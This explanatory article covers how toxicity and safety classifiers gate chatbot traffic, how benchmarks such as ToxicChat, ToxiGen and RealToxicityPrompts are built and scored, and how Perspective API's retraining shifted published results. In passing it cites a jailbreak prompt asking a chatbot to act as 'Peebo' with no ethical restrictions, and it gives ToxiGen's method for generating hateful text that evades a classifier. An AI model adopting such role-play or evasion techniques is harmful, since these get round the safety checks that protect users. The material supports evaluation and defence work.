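# Toxicity detection benchmarks and what AUC says about the quality of a safety classifier

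## How a toxicity classifier works and how it is scored

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be toxic or to break some other content policy. Newspapers and social platforms use these models to sort comments, and AI companies run them on messages between people and chatbots. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of texts already labeled, usually by people. They tend to report the result as one number, most often the F1 score or the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

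The meaning of "toxic" varies between classifiers. Perspective API, a comment-scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, applies the word to a comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion, according to its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. A chatbot operator usually has other concerns, and will want to stop a polite request for help building a bomb even though it would drive nobody out of a discussion. Under either policy, a positive is a text labeled as toxic or violating, and a negative is a benign text.

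### From score to decision

Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a tutorial for programmers, includes a sample comment that receives a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0. Before the score has any effect, someone has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with comments that score above it. The sample comment would exceed the default threshold of 0.8 in Coral, a newsroom comment system, but a newsroom that raised its threshold to 0.95 would let it through.

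A safety gate uses a classifier and a threshold to decide whether to block a message, allow it, or escalate it to a slower and more careful check. The operator has to choose the threshold, often with little guidance. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They criticise the use of ad hoc score thresholds such as 0.7, which many researchers did not report.

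The effect of a false alarm also depends on what the classifier's decision triggers. An automatic filter blocks the user's message, while a human moderator loses a few seconds reviewing it. Conversation AI, the research effort that produced Perspective's models, advised early on against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. It suggested using the scores to help human moderators choose what to review.

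Some gates have two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind design for catching requests for help with cyberattacks. A classifier that needs little compute scores every prompt. A prompt below the lower threshold passes, a prompt above the upper one counts as an attack, and a large language model classifies anything in between. With about 8 percent of prompts going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide.

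### Three kinds of classifier

Comment scorers are fairly small models that take a single text and return a number. Perspective is the standard example. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe one version in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. A neural network processes the comment as raw bytes, and a final layer converts the output into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 38 million records labeled by human annotators. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, scoring each text without the conversation around it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but a decade of published results depends on its scores.

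Guard models are language models that developers have trained to label another language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built an early one at Meta. They found the comment tools a poor fit for chatbots, partly because each tool enforces one fixed policy and partly because none of them separates the risk in a user's question from the risk in an assistant's answer. Llama Guard's input therefore has four parts:

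- the forbidden categories, with a description of each
- an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant
- the conversation
- the format for the answer

The model then generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The operator uses the probability of that word as the score. Without a score, the operator would have only the verdict and no threshold to adjust.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that takes a developer's policy, written in ordinary prose, and generates a chain of reasoning about it before giving a conclusion. A conventional classifier does not receive the policy as input and must learn it indirectly from thousands of labelled examples. However, OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the reasoning model.

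Probes are small classifiers that work on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text. The simplest kind takes the activations x at each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplies them by a learned set of weights w, and averages over the n tokens:

score = σ( b + (1/n) Σ w·x )

Here b is a learned constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2 percent of the model whose activations they use. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google runs in the public versions of Gemini.

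### Where a gate can sit

A gate on the prompt can stop a request before the chatbot generates anything, but it has to work from the request alone. A gate on the response can check what the chatbot actually wrote, but timing is difficult because chatbots display their answers as they generate them. According to *SentGuard* (2026), checking the complete response provides all the context but happens too late, while checking after every token is timely but leads to unstable decisions because the fragments carry so little meaning. SentGuard checks sentence by sentence and releases each stretch of text only after it passes.

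A gate can also cover the whole conversation, since an answer that looks harmless on its own may look harmful next to the question that prompted it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's version, called an "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt first, then scores the response in batches of tokens during generation, each time together with the prompt. The first version used about 50 percent more compute than the separate prompt and response classifiers it replaced. They reduced this by adding a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes roughly a tenth of it to the exchange classifier.

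When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a guard model can check that reasoning as well as the prompt and the final response. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guard models on all three and reports separate error rates for each. An error rate for one cannot be used as the error rate for another, because both the texts and the task differ.

### The confusion matrix and the basic rates

Suppose a chatbot service handles 1,000,000 messages a day and 1 percent of them violate its policy. The service runs a gate that flags 90 percent of the violating messages and, by mistake, 1 percent of the benign ones. Every message then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

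| | Gate flags it | Gate allows it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating message | 9,000 true positives | 1,000 false negatives | 10,000 |
| Benign message | 9,900 false positives | 980,100 true negatives | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of positives in the traffic, here 1 percent. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of positives that the gate flags, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign messages that it flags, here 9,900 out of 990,000, or 0.01. Each of these two rates uses counts from only one row of the table.

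Precision, which is computed down a column, is the share of flagged messages that really are violations. Here it is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48 percent. More than half of the messages this gate stops are benign, even though it flags only one benign message in a hundred, because benign messages outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1. Precision therefore changes with prevalence even when the gate stays the same.

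F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gate's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall cannot make up for poor precision. Accuracy, the share of all messages the gate classifies correctly, would be useless here because a gate that let everything through would score 99 percent, higher than this gate's 98.9 percent.

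The rates in the example are close to those of a real probe. The one that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments did slightly better on both counts, missing 8.58 percent of short attack prompts and flagging 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. They chose the threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 6.71 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, so its FPR depends on the mix of benign text used to measure it.

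*TRACE* singles out the guard model PolyGuard-8B for its balance on prompts, where it misses 9.58 percent of the unsafe ones and flags 9.11 percent of the safe ones. Its recall is close to that of the gate in the example. If its FPR held on the million messages, it would raise about 90,000 false alarms a day, and only one flagged message in eleven would be a violation. Benchmark prompts may well be harder than everyday traffic, so the real number of false alarms could be lower. Still, when nearly all messages are benign, an error rate that looks small on a benchmark can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

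The 1 percent figure is also an assumption, and it is high for a narrow policy. Anthropic's gate, for example, covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, or 500 in a million.

F1 also depends on where the operator sets the cutoff between safe and unsafe. The guard models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a third label, "controversial", between the two. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. For the largest model, switching from strict to loose mode raises F1 (here out of 100) from 68.9 to 82.8 on the prompt benchmark ToxicChat, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another prompt benchmark.

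The report's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better of two modes on each benchmark. An operator cannot choose modes this way, because live messages do not come sorted by benchmark. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the report's 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competing guard model.

### When the threshold moves

The gate's TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.01 are its classifier's rates at the threshold in use, and this pair of rates is the gate's operating point. If the operator lowers the threshold, the gate catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces both. Both rates are 1 when the gate flags everything and 0 when it flags nothing.

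The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold between those extremes. AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

Toxicity classifiers can look excellent when measured by AUC. Lees and colleagues report AUCs from 0.969 to 0.982 for the models they compared on English comments from Perspective's own traffic. But AUC does not depend on any particular threshold, and an operator must choose one to use a classifier as a gate.

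Two classifiers with nearly equal AUCs can also perform quite differently once their thresholds are set. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the guard models Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard reach AUCs of 0.913 and 0.897 on one of the test sets. With thresholds chosen to keep the FPR at or below 0.1, Llama Guard 4 catches 83 percent of the positives and Qwen3Guard catches 69 percent, so Qwen3Guard misses nearly twice as many. An FPR of 0.1 is already high, since it would mean 99,000 false alarms a day on the million messages.

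A threshold that works in one setting may not work in another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that a probe for harmful requests keeps a similar AUC when researchers move it from a base language model to two of that model's successors. But a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

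Someone setting up a toxicity classifier to block messages on a service needs to know how many violations it will miss and how many innocent messages it will stop, on that service's own traffic and at the chosen threshold. They usually have an AUC or F1 score from a benchmark instead, and the question is how well a high score predicts those errors.

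## What toxicity benchmarks contain and what they measure

The phrase "toxicity benchmark" covers two different tests. A detection benchmark tests a classifier by having it score texts that already have labels, usually from people, and measuring how well its scores match those labels. A generation benchmark tests a language model by having it write text and measuring how often a classifier grades that text as toxic, so the classifier's mistakes directly affect the language model's score.

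*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark suite known as HELM, tests both whether language models can detect toxic text and whether they write it. A model could be good at detecting toxic comments and still write them. In the detection task, the model reads a comment from a news site and answers whether it is toxic, and the answer is checked against human labels. In other parts of the suite, the models write freely and Perspective API scores the output.

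Someone choosing a classifier for a safety gate needs results from detection benchmarks. A low toxicity rate on a generation benchmark describes the language model that wrote the text, as judged by one classifier. The two kinds of results are easy to confuse because the same dataset can be used for both. For example, researchers built ToxiGen to train and test classifiers, and others now use it to try to elicit toxic text from language models.

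### From talk pages to chatbot prompts

The early datasets came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected more than 100,000 comments and asked ten crowd workers per comment whether it was a personal attack. Their classifier matched the pooled judgement of three crowd workers, as measured by AUC and rank correlation.

Jigsaw followed in 2018 with a public Kaggle competition that ranked entrants by AUC. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, the dataset has about 160,000 talk-page comments, which 5,000 crowd workers rated for toxicity. The dataset also has labels for four sub-types.

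Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, shut down in 2017 and left about two million comments behind. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released the comments with toxicity labels and also labeled 450,000 of them for the identity groups they mention. Each comment had up to ten annotators, and some had more, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). The dataset stores the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. Researchers often convert that share to a yes-or-no label by majority, which gives a comment that six of ten annotators found toxic the same label as one that all ten found toxic.

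Classifiers trained on scraped comments tend to rely on swearwords and the names of frequently attacked groups. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset in which those cues don't help. The researchers collected a set of benign sentences and a set of hateful ones for each of 13 minority groups. They gave samples from each set to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which generated more sentences of the same kind. The dataset has 274,186 statements, half toxic and half benign, and 98.2 percent contain no slur or profanity.

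ToxiGen labels each statement according to its prompt, so a statement counts as toxic if GPT-3 wrote it after toxic examples. Human annotators checked a hard subset and judged 94.5 percent of the statements labeled toxic to be hate speech, so this method works fairly well but leaves some wrong labels.

For 14,174 of the statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues also steered GPT-3 against an existing classifier. As GPT-3 generates a sentence, the method ranks the candidates for the next word by

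λ₁ log p(next word) + λ₂ log p(wrong class)

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and keeps the sentence fluent. The second comes from the classifier. After a toxic prompt the wrong class is "benign", so the search favours hateful sentences that the classifier labels benign. After a benign prompt it favours harmless sentences that the classifier labels toxic. Both weights were 0.5. The classifier was a version of HateBERT, a model trained on Reddit posts, so the statements were generated to be hard for HateBERT. Another classifier may label them more accurately without being better in general.

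HateCheck, a 2021 test suite by Röttger and colleagues, consists of 3,728 short cases, mostly built from templates, that test particular abilities. Some contain misspelt slurs, for example, and others quote hate speech to condemn it. Researchers usually report a separate accuracy for each ability. An overall average would depend on how many cases of each type the suite happens to include.

Companies that run chatbots care about other kinds of harmful content besides hate. OpenAI's moderation set, published in 2022, has 1,680 texts labeled for sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment and hate, so a text can be a positive without insulting anyone.

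*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first toxicity dataset built from real conversations between people and a chatbot. Its prompts are a random sample of the opening messages people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in 2023. Four researchers did the labelling, and 7.1 percent of the 10,166 prompts were labelled toxic.

Some of those labels did not come from people. In the first batch of 7,599 prompts, the researchers labeled the 4,668 with the lowest Perspective scores as non-toxic without reading them, a shortcut that missed only one toxic prompt in 48 in a trial. They computed precision, recall and F1 on the prompts that people had read. Those prompts include all the known positives, so roughly 13 percent of them are toxic, nearly double the share in the full dataset. They also exclude many of the easy benign prompts, which probably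 makes a classifier's false-positive rate higher than it would be on all of the demo's traffic.

Developers of guard models mostly use datasets based on a written safety policy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of content moderators, covers several of them. BeaverTails labels a prompt and its response as a pair, and the pair is positive if it involves any of 14 kinds of harm. Aegis labels a prompt or an interaction as safe or unsafe and lists the categories it violates. WildGuard includes adversarial prompts, which people or models wrote to evade a safety system. XSTest contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. It was originally designed to test whether chatbots refuse too much, and for a classifier it mainly tests for false alarms.

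| Dataset | Unit judged | Source of the texts | Who labelled them | Share of positives | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw 2018 | Comment | Wikipedia talk pages | Crowd workers | About 10% | AUC |
| Civil Comments | Comment | News sites, 2015–2017 | Crowd workers | About 8% | AUC |
| ToxiGen | Statement about a group | GPT-3 | The prompt sets the label; people checked a subset | 50.1% | AUC |
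| HateCheck | Short test case | Researchers | Researchers, with annotators as a check | About 69% | Accuracy per ability |
| OpenAI moderation set | Short text | OpenAI's collection | OpenAI, under its own policy | About 31% | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| ToxicChat | User prompt | Vicuna demo | Four researchers, with Perspective as a filter | 7.1% | Precision, recall, F1 |
| BeaverTails | Prompt and response | Prompts with model-written answers | Human annotators | 50% in Hu's sample | F1 |
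| Aegis | Prompt or interaction | Prompts and chatbot dialogues | An ensemble, by Hu's account | 50% in Hu's sample | F1 |
| WildGuard | Prompt | Largely synthetic prompts | Human annotators | 50% in Hu's sample | F1 |
| XSTest | Prompt | Researchers | Researchers | 50% in Hu's sample | Refusal or false-positive rate |

The share of positives in a benchmark is mostly the builders' choice. Hartvigsen and colleagues list ten earlier datasets in which it ranges from 5 to 100 percent. One good reason to raise it is that an even split gives misses and false alarms equal weight, though Hu points out that if every text were harmful, a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Raising the share also raises precision and F1. In the earlier million-message example, about half of the gate's flags were right, but on an even split 99 percent would be.

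### What the labels encode

The label "toxic" means different things in different datasets. HELM's example from Civil Comments is a news comment labeled toxic that includes the words "show me where the K12 education has been 'gutted'. Simply preposterous." The comment is rude to the person it answers, which can be enough under a definition based on rudeness. But it attacks no group, and a chatbot operator would have little reason to block it.

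ToxiGen's positive examples are hateful statements. One is the claim that a group has been "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". It contains no coarse language, and Hartvigsen and colleagues list it among the toxic sentences that existing classifiers misclassified as neutral. They also list a sentence that classifiers wrongly flag as toxic, "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

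In ToxicChat, one user asks the chatbot to pretend to be "Peebo", a chatbot with no ethical restrictions. The request insults nobody and mentions no group, but Lin and colleagues treat such jailbreaks as a special case of toxic input because the user is trying to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text. Jailbreaks make up 1.75 percent of the dataset, and the researchers gave them an extra label.

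So a positive may be a rude comment, a hateful claim or an attempt at misuse, and in the guard-model datasets it may be any breach of a written policy. A classifier that had learned the Civil Comments rule perfectly would still fail on the Peebo prompt, and its low score on ToxicChat would reflect a difference in rules as much as a lack of skill. Hartmann and colleagues report a similar case in their survey of research on Perspective. Researchers compared Perspective's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress with human labels for political incivility, and F1 at the best threshold was only 0.33.

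Hartmann and colleagues note that when a benchmark does encode toxicity, its labels usually come from the same annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data. A high score then shows that Perspective has learned the scheme well, but not that the scheme captures what people mean by toxicity.

Labels can be quite consistent when they follow a single policy. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label 150 texts from six benchmarks, giving them each benchmark's policy but not its labels. Agreement with the benchmarks' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.8. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures may be inflated, since some of these public texts may have been in the models' training data. Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from their policies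 rather than careless labelling.

Builders can also make a benchmark less ambiguous than real traffic by dropping the doubtful cases. ToxiGen's human-checked subset has toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu counts statements rated 4 or 5 as toxic and those rated 1 or 2 as non-toxic, and leaves out every statement rated 3. This is sensible for a yes-or-no test, but a deployed classifier also has to handle statements like the ones left out.

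### Grading what a language model writes

The best-known generation benchmark is the one by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They wanted to know how often a language model turns toxic when it continues an ordinary piece of text. They built and ran the test as follows:

1. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective.
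2. They sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, from 0 to 0.25 up to 0.75 to 1.
3. They cut each sentence in half. The first half became the prompt, and Perspective scored it again on its own. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic.
4. A language model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scored those too.

The benchmark uses no human labels. It has two main metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the toxicity probability was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones.

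The 0.48 is the share of non-toxic prompts for which GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, so it is higher than the chance that any single continuation is toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reports results for the same small GPT-2 with one continuation per prompt, and about 4.2 percent of those from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. That study used a subset of the prompts and a later Perspective model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 25 tries would account for most of the gap.

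Taking the worst of 25 continuations also magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose a language model never writes anything toxic, but the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its continuations. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 percent, so the model would get a toxicity probability of 0.22. In practice the errors would cluster on certain prompts, which lowers the figure, but even a small false-positive rate can raise this metric considerably.

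Gehman and colleagues supported their use of Perspective by citing its AUC of 0.97, which was measured on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. They also compared Perspective's labels with their own. The labels agreed on 88 percent of 100 web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and on 80 percent of 100 GPT-2 texts, with a correlation of 0.65. The samples are small, but Perspective did worse on machine-written text, which is what it scores in this benchmark.

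HELM reuses the prompts and also scores toxicity with Perspective. Its builders knew that newer toxicity detectors might be better, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* explains that they preferred Perspective because researchers had tested it so heavily that its limitations were well known. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a measuring instrument, provided that the instrument stays the same.

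HELM also changed the procedure by using 1,000 of the prompts, with five continuations for each. Its main metric is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the judge flags. Because of these changes, HELM's results are not directly comparable with the original ones, according to AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of benchmark data. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite, uses only toxic prompts from the dataset and reports the share of completions that score below 0.5. Scores reported under the name RealToxicityPrompts can therefore measure different quantities.

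### How Perspective became the standard judge

Perspective launched in 2017, after a surge in online abuse. That same year, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Perspective was free, returned scores in a tenth of a second, and eventually covered 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its spread in research to these advantages, Google's reputation, and a network effect. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM relied on it, other researchers had to use it too to get comparable results.

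Of the 241 papers they found, 18 are critiques. They sorted the other 223 by how the researchers used Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A classifier to test or compare against | 83 |
| Grading or probing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in studies of online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering the training data of language models | 29 |

In 140 of the 223, then, Perspective was the instrument and its errors became part of the finding.

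Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for annotators required only one of the two. A crude joke that nobody minds is therefore toxic under the annotators' rule but not under the public definition. Perspective was trained on the annotators' labels, so its scores don't measure quite what the public definition describes.

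The second condition is itself doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds. Some readers evidently stay because of the toxic posts, so the effect of toxicity depends on the reader as well as the text.

Perspective also had limits that were harder to see. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw didn't document this limit. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without version numbers or a log of changes. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all.

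Closed competitors, however, may be no better than Jigsaw's product. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and tests of the product's biases, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is why its failures are so well documented.

### What happened when the judge changed

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the retraining by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with Perspective in February 2023. The texts were the same as in 2020, but around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. They reported a net fall of 49 percent in toxic prompts, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46 percent.

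The prompts whose scores changed most suggest that the new model was often correcting mistakes. Perspective scored the statement that Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club at 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. The score for a sentence that began by calling arthropods invertebrate animals fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Many of the prompts whose scores rose contained obvious swearwords inside longer words, which the old model had missed. These are extreme cases and may not be typical of all 10,000 prompts, but they show that some prompts the benchmark still labels toxic never were.

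In April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored output of its 37 language models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic, after its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. This small change moved it 12 places because many models had similar toxic fractions. After the rescoring, 17th and 34th place differed by only 0.018.

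Research on making models less toxic has a related problem, because researchers testing a new method often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of recomputing them. Later versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so the new method gets an unfair advantage. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from UDDIA, a method from late 2022, a few months later, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. They also rescored its rivals at the same time, and UDDIA compared less well with them than it had in the original paper.

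To fix this, they propose storing the generated text and rescoring all of it whenever a new model is added to the comparison. That will work only until Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

After the closure, researchers can still test classifiers against Wikipedia comments, Civil Comments and ToxicChat, because those datasets have stored labels. RealToxicityPrompts and the toxicity part of HELM lose the tool that scores model outputs, so nobody will be able to add a new language model to the old rankings on the same terms or check an old score by running it again.

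Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores as a fixed baseline for comparing new classifiers, but they can't use the archive to score new text, such as future language model output.

Results from a replacement classifier would not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects the same definition of toxicity, but it covers seven languages instead of 18. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model may change while the name stays the same, which would repeat the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found. Guard models accept a written policy, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic. An open model with a fixed version and a published policy would at least let others repeat the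 measurement.

### One classifier as filter and judge

Developers of language models have used Perspective to clean their training data, as Google and DeepMind report doing, and researchers have then used it to grade the finished models. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation, and it would remain a problem even if Perspective were never retrained.

When the same classifier filters a model's training data and scores its output, the benchmark doesn't penalize two kinds of filtering error. If the classifier misses a hateful text that contains no slurs, the text stays in the training data and the model may learn to write like it. The classifier then misses the model's hateful output too, so the model gets a good toxicity score. The classifier also removes harmless text that it wrongly flags as toxic, including some in African-American English. The model then learns less about how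 the affected communities write, which the toxicity score doesn't measure.

The experiment by Surana and colleagues contains a milder version. They tested DExperts, a method that adjusts a language model's choice of each next word with the help of two other models. One of these, the expert, has trained on non-toxic comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones:

P(word) ∝ P_base(word) × (P_expert(word) / P_anti(word))^α

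A word becomes more probable when the expert model gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and α sets the strength of this effect. Both models were trained on a Jigsaw comment dataset, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. With α at 1.5, every continuation scored below 0.5 for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, as did 98.5 percent for prompts from ToxiGen.

The evaluation is less circular here, because people labelled the comments used to train the two helper models. The improvement is probably real for crude language. The ToxiGen figure is less trustworthy, because ToxiGen consists almost entirely of statements without slurs, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate without slurs. Some of the 98.5 percent may be hateful continuations that Perspective missed. Having people label a sample of the output would show how many,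 and it is the simplest way to avoid circular evaluation in general. Gehman and colleagues did this in 2020 with their 100 GPT-2 texts.

### When the task changes

Generation benchmarks also fix the task that the language model performs. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, changed it. They took the inputs of four benchmarks and told five models to summarise each input instead of continuing or answering it. Besides RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, they used DoNotAnswer, a set of harmful instructions that a model should refuse, and HarmBench, where the score is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. Each benchmark kept a classifier of its own as judge. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates say little about current systems, but the size of the shifts is informative:

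| Responses counted as harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo, original task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, summary | Mistral 7B, original task | Mistral 7B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer (not refused) | 8.0% | 62.5% | 25.1% | 59.0% |
| ToxiGen, hateful inputs | 1.5% | 29.0% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic inputs | 3.2% | 18.1% | 5.9% | 24.4% |
| HarmBench | 39.0% | 25.0% | 89.0% | 13.0% |

On DoNotAnswer and ToxiGen's hateful inputs, the harmful share rose for all five models. On the toxic inputs from RealToxicityPrompts, it rose for all but Llama 2. On HarmBench, it fell for all five, though only slightly for three.

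Gugg and colleagues read the increases as a safety weakness that the usual tests overlook, because a well-aligned model shouldn't reproduce harmful content in a summary. Whether it should depends on what the summary is for. They had instructed the models to capture the core intent of the input without leaving anything out, and a faithful summary of a hateful sentence repeats the hateful claim. A classifier given only the summary will flag it, but a moderator who had asked for that summary would call it correct. On DoNotAnswer the judge counts refusals, and a model that describes a dangerous request in one sentence hasn't refused, but it hasn't helped anyone carry out the request either. The same reasoning explains the HarmBench result, since summarizing a request doesn't carry it out.

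The rates therefore changed partly because the models behaved differently and partly because each judge's definition of harm suits some tasks better than others. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Either way, a harm rate from a completion test poorly predicts the harm rate of a product that summarises documents.

Gugg and colleagues also ran all four judges on every response and compared their verdicts in pairs. Most pairs had a kappa below 0.2. The highest was 0.38, between the judges from DoNotAnswer and HarmBench on HarmBench's own inputs. Perspective and the ToxiGen judge reached 0.33 on RealToxicityPrompts. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is rare, as "harmful" often was here, so these values make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. But several pairs agreed barely more often than chance, so a language model's harm rate can depend heavily on which of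 these classifiers grades its responses.

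## When annotators disagree about what is toxic

A detection benchmark needs one label per text, but several annotators usually judge each text, and they often disagree. Most builders take the majority vote and need another rule for texts without a majority. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) counts a tie on an Aegis 2.0 prompt as unsafe. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected three judgments for each item in its test set, allowed "unsure" as an answer, and removed the items on which no two annotators agreed.

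A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was, and it depends partly on which annotators happened to see the text. Suppose 60 percent of readers would call a comment toxic. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it toxic only 65 percent of the time, so about one time in three the label will be the opposite of what most readers think. With five annotators the figure rises to 68 percent, and with fifteen to 79 percent. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per text, more than most toxicity benchmarks have.

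They also warn that some disagreement comes from careless annotators or from texts that lack the context needed to judge them, rather than from differences of opinion. Comparing a classifier with every individual vote would therefore penalize it for annotators' mistakes.

### Scoring a classifier against every opinion

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate real disagreement from noise. They try to recover each annotator's stable opinion, or "primary label", which is the answer the annotator would give most often if asked about the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers.

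They applied the method to the Civil Comments data that Jigsaw used for a later Kaggle competition. It contains 100,696 annotations in which someone rated the same comment again. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the comments into 20 bands by how the votes split. In each band, measure r, the rate at which annotators contradict themselves when they see a comment again.
2. Convert r into a flip rate f, the chance that any one vote differs from the annotator's stable opinion. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
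3. Infer the share s of annotators whose stable opinion is "toxic". The observed share p mixes unflipped toxic opinions with flipped non-toxic ones, so p = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Solving for s gives s = (p − f) / (1 − 2f).
4. Draw ten labels per comment from the stable opinions, and compare the classifier's single prediction with each of them.

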